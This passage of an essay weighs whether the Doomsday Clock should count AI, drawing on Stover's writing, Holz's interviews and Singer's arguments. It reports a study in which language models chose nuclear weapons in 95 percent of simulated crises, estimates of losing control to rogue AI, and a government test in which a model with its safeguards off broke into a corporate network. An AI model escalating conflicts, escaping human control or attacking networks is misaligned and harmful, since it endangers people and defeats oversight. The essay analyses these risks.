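Later figures from OpenAI suggest that many people are in this position. The company estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure comes to more than a million people a week. These figures don't show that ChatGPT made them ill, since any product with so many users will have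 large numbers of people in danger among them. Stover reports that 12.3 million American adults seriously thought about suicide in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. But her question about what happens when a chatbot gives a patient bad advice matters much more at that scale than it did for one small app.

Stover ends with a prediction by Chai's makers that half of all people would have an "AI best friend" within two years. She makes no recommendations and does not fully answer the question in her title.

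Two years later, the Bulletin's editors included the essay among 22 archive articles they opened to all readers for the magazine's 80th anniversary. The list that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) sent to subscribers also includes work by Albert Einstein, Hans Bethe and Mikhail Gorbachev. Stover is the only writer on it with two articles of her own, this essay and a 2018 piece about *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war. Judging by the titles, the essay is the only one of the 22 articles about AI.

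### Election security

Stover's 2024 interview was with Lawrence Norden, who works on elections at the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school. It appeared in a magazine issue on elections and democracy. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How to protect elections and democracy in a critical year* (2024), the editors described it as a detailed look at how ballots and ballot counting work and why it would be so hard to produce a false result. One reason, they wrote, was that 99 percent of American polling places now had a printout of each electronic vote, which they had not had a decade or so earlier, and officials could use these printouts in an audit or full recount.

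The editors also listed the interview on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *artificial intelligence* page, although their summary of it doesn't mention AI. Paper records are a good defense against some of the AI threats people fear. If someone used AI to write better malicious code and broke into a voting machine, officials could count the printouts. But paper records don't help against a deepfake that persuades people to stay at home, because an accurate count can't recover votes that were never cast. They also only partly answer false claims of fraud, since people who have given up on telling fact from fiction, as Gilchrist feared, may not believe the recount either.

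Norden's colleagues had come to a similar view of the machinery a year earlier. The Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* (2023) reported that many election officials had grave concerns about generative AI. AI had made old weaknesses more urgent, and the paper recommended that election offices and their suppliers follow practices that experts had been urging them to adopt for more than a decade.

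What voters read and believe is harder to protect. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Norden about a new Brennan Center brief on whether AI fights or fuels election disinformation. By then, millions of people were using chatbots to look up election information as well as to create it. Stover had a similar worry in 2023, when she wrote about people trusting confident answers that they can't easily check, though in an election a wrong date or polling place could keep someone from voting.

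## Should the Clock count AI, and where does Stover's work bear on that?

There is a good case for counting AI as a threat multiplier, something that makes nuclear war, engineered disease and political failure more likely. It is much less clear that AI could end civilization by itself, although the Board's chair takes that possibility more seriously than one would guess from the Clock statements. Stover's articles strengthen the case for AI as a threat multiplier but have little bearing on whether it could end civilization alone.

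### The case for counting AI

People who speak for the Bulletin often begin with the speed of new technology. In January 2024, The Verge quoted one of them saying that technology was "outpacing our ability to govern" it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告* (2026), says that Daniel Holz, the Board's chair, called AI an extremely urgent threat in September 2026 and compared its power to that of the atom. The report adds that AI may be harder to govern than the bomb, because private companies develop most of it and there is no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI.

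Many technologies have developed faster than the law without endangering civilization, so the Board also has to explain how AI could lead to catastrophe. On nuclear weapons, it argues that commanders may rely too heavily on AI for advice. It made its fullest argument about disease in the biology section of the 2026 statement. There the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that AI models could now design new, working viruses, that few safeguards existed against misuse, and that companies had little incentive to add them. It concluded that the risk of harm from such tools had grown during the year.

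The argument about disinformation is broader. Holz told CBS News that AI was "supercharging" false information, which made all the other threats harder to address. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) quotes a speaker on the underlying idea that "without truth you can't have trust."

A threat multiplier can matter a great deal without destroying anything itself. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year and bad advice from AI raises it to 1.2 percent, the chance of at least one nuclear war over 25 years rises from about 22 percent to about 26 percent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real effect. But they show why the Board can count AI without first settling whether AI could wipe out humanity.

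### One hand for several dangers

One objection is that a single clock hand can't combine such different risks. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, suggests that AI fits the Clock's imagery especially badly. It compares AI to nuclear winter, the long and uncertain chain of disruption that could follow a nuclear war, rather than to the war itself. If that is right, AI may do its damage gradually, without a clear moment to call midnight.

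Holz defended the single setting in a February 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, who hosts a show about the risk of extinction from AI. He argued that the dangers are too entangled to separate. If an AI system in charge of nuclear weapons hallucinated and started a war, he asked, would nuclear weapons or AI have ended civilization? The 2024 Clock statement had blamed the weapons in a similar case, but Holz left the question open. He has been trying to write a "doomsday equation" and has found that each danger alone gives a reasonable-sounding number, but even mild interactions between the dangers change the result radically.

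This is a good reason for the Board to consider the dangers together, but not to publish only one number. According to Holz, groups of specialists already write papers on each subject and present them to the full Board, which then reaches a consensus without using mathematics. The Board could publish each group's opinion on whether its own danger had grown. Holz himself gave Shapira a much more informative answer than "85 seconds", saying he would be shocked if the chance of civilization ending, from all causes and over roughly a century, were below 20 percent, and that he thought 30 to 50 percent more likely.

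Holz also said that the Board treats its subjects equally "because they're all equally a concern", and that AI increasingly dominates the category of disruptive technologies. Equal treatment is hard to defend as an estimate of risk, since Holz agreed in the same interview that climate change would probably kill fewer people directly in the coming decades than a nuclear war could. Equal treatment makes more sense as a way to stop readers from dismissing any of the dangers.

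### Politics and money

The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Doomsday Clock Is Wrong* (2020) argues that the Clock reflects liberal opinion presented as science. The conservative think tank complained that the Board blamed the United States for the decline of arms control and overlooked Russia's treaty violations and new weapons. It also noted that the hand did not move in 2016, when North Korea tested two nuclear weapons and Barack Obama was president.

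The Clock's history doesn't fit this neatly. The Board moved the hand closer to midnight in January 2015, under Obama, and in January 2023, under Joe Biden. It also did so in January 2017, at the first regular announcement after both North Korean tests. Donald Trump had just taken office by then, so each side can use that example.

The Heritage Foundation did not mention AI, but its objection applies to some of what the Board has written about AI since. The Board called Trump's repeal of an AI safety order "dangerous," a political judgment that people who think such rules mostly hold up useful research will disagree with. They can still worry about AI-designed viruses, because a model's ability to design one doesn't depend on who is president.

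Money is another possible source of bias. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, gave the Bulletin a $315,975 grant for articles on how AI developers gain power in politics, information and the military (Future of Life Institute, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2025). The magazine acknowledged this support in *The AI Power Trip* (2025), which announced the resulting year-long series. The grant pays for journalism, not for setting the Clock, and the Board was warning about AI six years earlier. Still, the grant gives the Bulletin a financial reason to keep writing about the dangers of AI.

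### Would anyone let AI start a nuclear war?

Peter W. Singer, whose books are on US military reading lists, thinks people are worrying about the wrong thing. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he discusses a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises, and replies that no government would give a model that choice. He argues that political leaders, especially dictators, don't hand over their most important decisions. American law calls for a human in the loop, and Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

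Singer also argues that armies have little use for AI in this role. They want it for finding and hitting moving targets quickly, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets chosen in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions.

This argument is persuasive about who will have the authority to launch. It also counts against the more dramatic warnings. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reported one from Nobel laureates and religious leaders at the Vatican in July 2026, who said an "AI-nuke nexus" was rapidly eroding human control. But Singer is wrong to attribute the Clock's 2026 move to fear of AI in nuclear decision-making. A press release from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists AI as one of several major factors, and the Board assumed in its nuclear warning that a human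 would make the final decision.

Singer also doubts that leaders would follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. But that advice helps form their judgment, especially when they have only minutes to decide. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing systems could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overload leaders with information. Herbert Lin sits on the Board, so the article is a fair guide to at least one member's fears.

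Singer's view is closer to the Board's than his title suggests. He believes AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, because it fuels an arms race, spreads misperceptions and helps guide maneuvering missiles that are harder to detect early. Such missiles could cut the time for a decision from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. That makes AI a threat multiplier, whether or not it ever launches missiles itself. Singer and the Board differ mainly on the remedy. He would limit the missiles first, while the Board wants talks about AI in nuclear command. His proposal would be easier to enforce, since inspectors can count missiles but would struggle to find out what software an officer had consulted.

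### Does the Board underrate extinction from AI?

Shapira thinks the Board worries too little about AI. He told Holz that the Board had never explicitly acknowledged the risk of misalignment, in which a superintelligent AI pursues goals of its own and people cannot turn it off. He put AI "in a league of its own" because the world has managed to survive decades of nuclear danger but would get no second chance if it lost control of such a system.

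Holz conceded much of this. He said the Board discusses misalignment and that it is one reason for calling AI a growing concern, though "we may not explicitly list it". He put the chance of rogue AI by 2050 at 10 to 20 percent, with a lot of uncertainty. Shapira then treated this as the chance of extinction, but Holz had been answering a question about losing control, and said he was "more fuzzy" on what would happen afterward.

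Even a 10 percent chance of losing control of AI is alarming, and the January statement doesn't mention that the Board's chair believes there is such a chance. Jon Wolfsthal, a member who works on nuclear policy, is also worried. He endorsed a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as a compelling case that superhuman AI "would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation".

The Bulletin's language has also become less cautious. In February 2024 Rachel Bronson, then its president, said of AI, "we're not yet convinced that it's existential". Its *2025 Annual Report* includes AI among "human-caused existential threats". But an annual report is written partly to impress donors, and the phrase may only be a convenient label for everything the magazine covers.

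Holz's first main defense was that a "cloud of uncertainty" surrounds AI, while the near misses of the Cold War provide real evidence about nuclear war. When Shapira suggested a nuclear risk of about 1 percent a year, Holz called that very optimistic. His second defense was that the Board tries to look at what has changed over the past year instead of making predictions.

The uncertainty is real, but the Board does not always wait for a danger to appear. In its 2026 statement, it called mirror life a potentially existential threat and asked governments to prevent it, although nobody has created it. Perhaps the Board endorses that warning more readily because 38 scientists from nine countries made it together, whereas experts on AI disagree. That would be a reasonable distinction, and the Board could explain it in a sentence or two. It came close in 2024, when it described the disagreement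 about AI and extinction.

A study in The Lancet named the malicious use of AI and nuclear war as threats of human extinction this century, though it judged both unlikely, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). The study supports counting AI as a major danger, but malicious use means people doing harm with AI, which is closer to the Board's concerns than to Shapira's.

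### Developments since January 2026

The January statement has held up better on biology than on hacking. Scientists have since used AI to produce new viruses, and Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues that there is still time to build defenses against AI-enabled weapons. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) mentions cybersecurity only in a list of military uses of AI. In December the UK's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a test of whether OpenAI's models could break into a company network with no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The speed of progress surprised the institute, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest'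 UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute had turned off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network, so a real attack would be harder, and the test doesn't show that the models could break into a missile base. But the Board named "cyber sabotage" as a particular concern in 2019, and these results give it a strong reason to return to the subject.

### Where Stover's work fits

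Stover's work bears mainly on the Board's argument about disinformation. That argument holds only if AI makes it harder for people to agree on facts and the disagreement stops them from dealing with some larger danger. Stover is good on how AI misleads people about the facts, through deepfakes in her interview with Garlin Gilchrist and through chatbots' confident mistakes in her essay. But the paper ballots discussed in her interview with Lawrence Norden still give officials facts they can check.

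Bronson shared Gilchrist's fear about the confusion of fact and fiction. In her introduction to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2019 statement, she linked it to "anomie and political paralysis" and warned that it was undermining the ability to solve "the big problems of our time". She may not have got the idea from Stover, since she traced it to the Board's 2017 complaint about leaders who defied scientific truths, and that complaint came out before Stover's interview.

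The damage from losing shared facts depends on the danger. The American and Soviet governments spread propaganda about each other throughout the Cold War and still signed arms treaties, because their negotiators could talk privately and had their own ways of checking. Widespread disbelief would do more harm to efforts to fight a pandemic or cut carbon emissions, which require the cooperation of millions of people. Stover's concern with shared facts therefore supports the Board's argument more strongly for disease and climate change than for nuclear weapons.

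Stover's work doesn't show that AI could bring midnight by itself. Holz described midnight as the end of civilization, with no electricity or functioning governments. Mental illness and dependence on chatbots could become much more common without bringing the world anywhere near that point. The extinction that Jaron Lanier predicted would qualify, but Stover doesn't develop his idea. A reader could accept all her evidence and think that AI belongs on the Clock only as a threat multiplier.

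Stover's most useful point for the Board may be that people stop checking a source that is usually right, though she never applied it to weapons. An officer whose AI system has correctly identified a hundred false alarms will be inclined to believe it the next time, when it may be wrong. This is also a problem for Singer's argument, because a president can keep sole authority over a launch and still depend on advisers who no longer check the computer's output.
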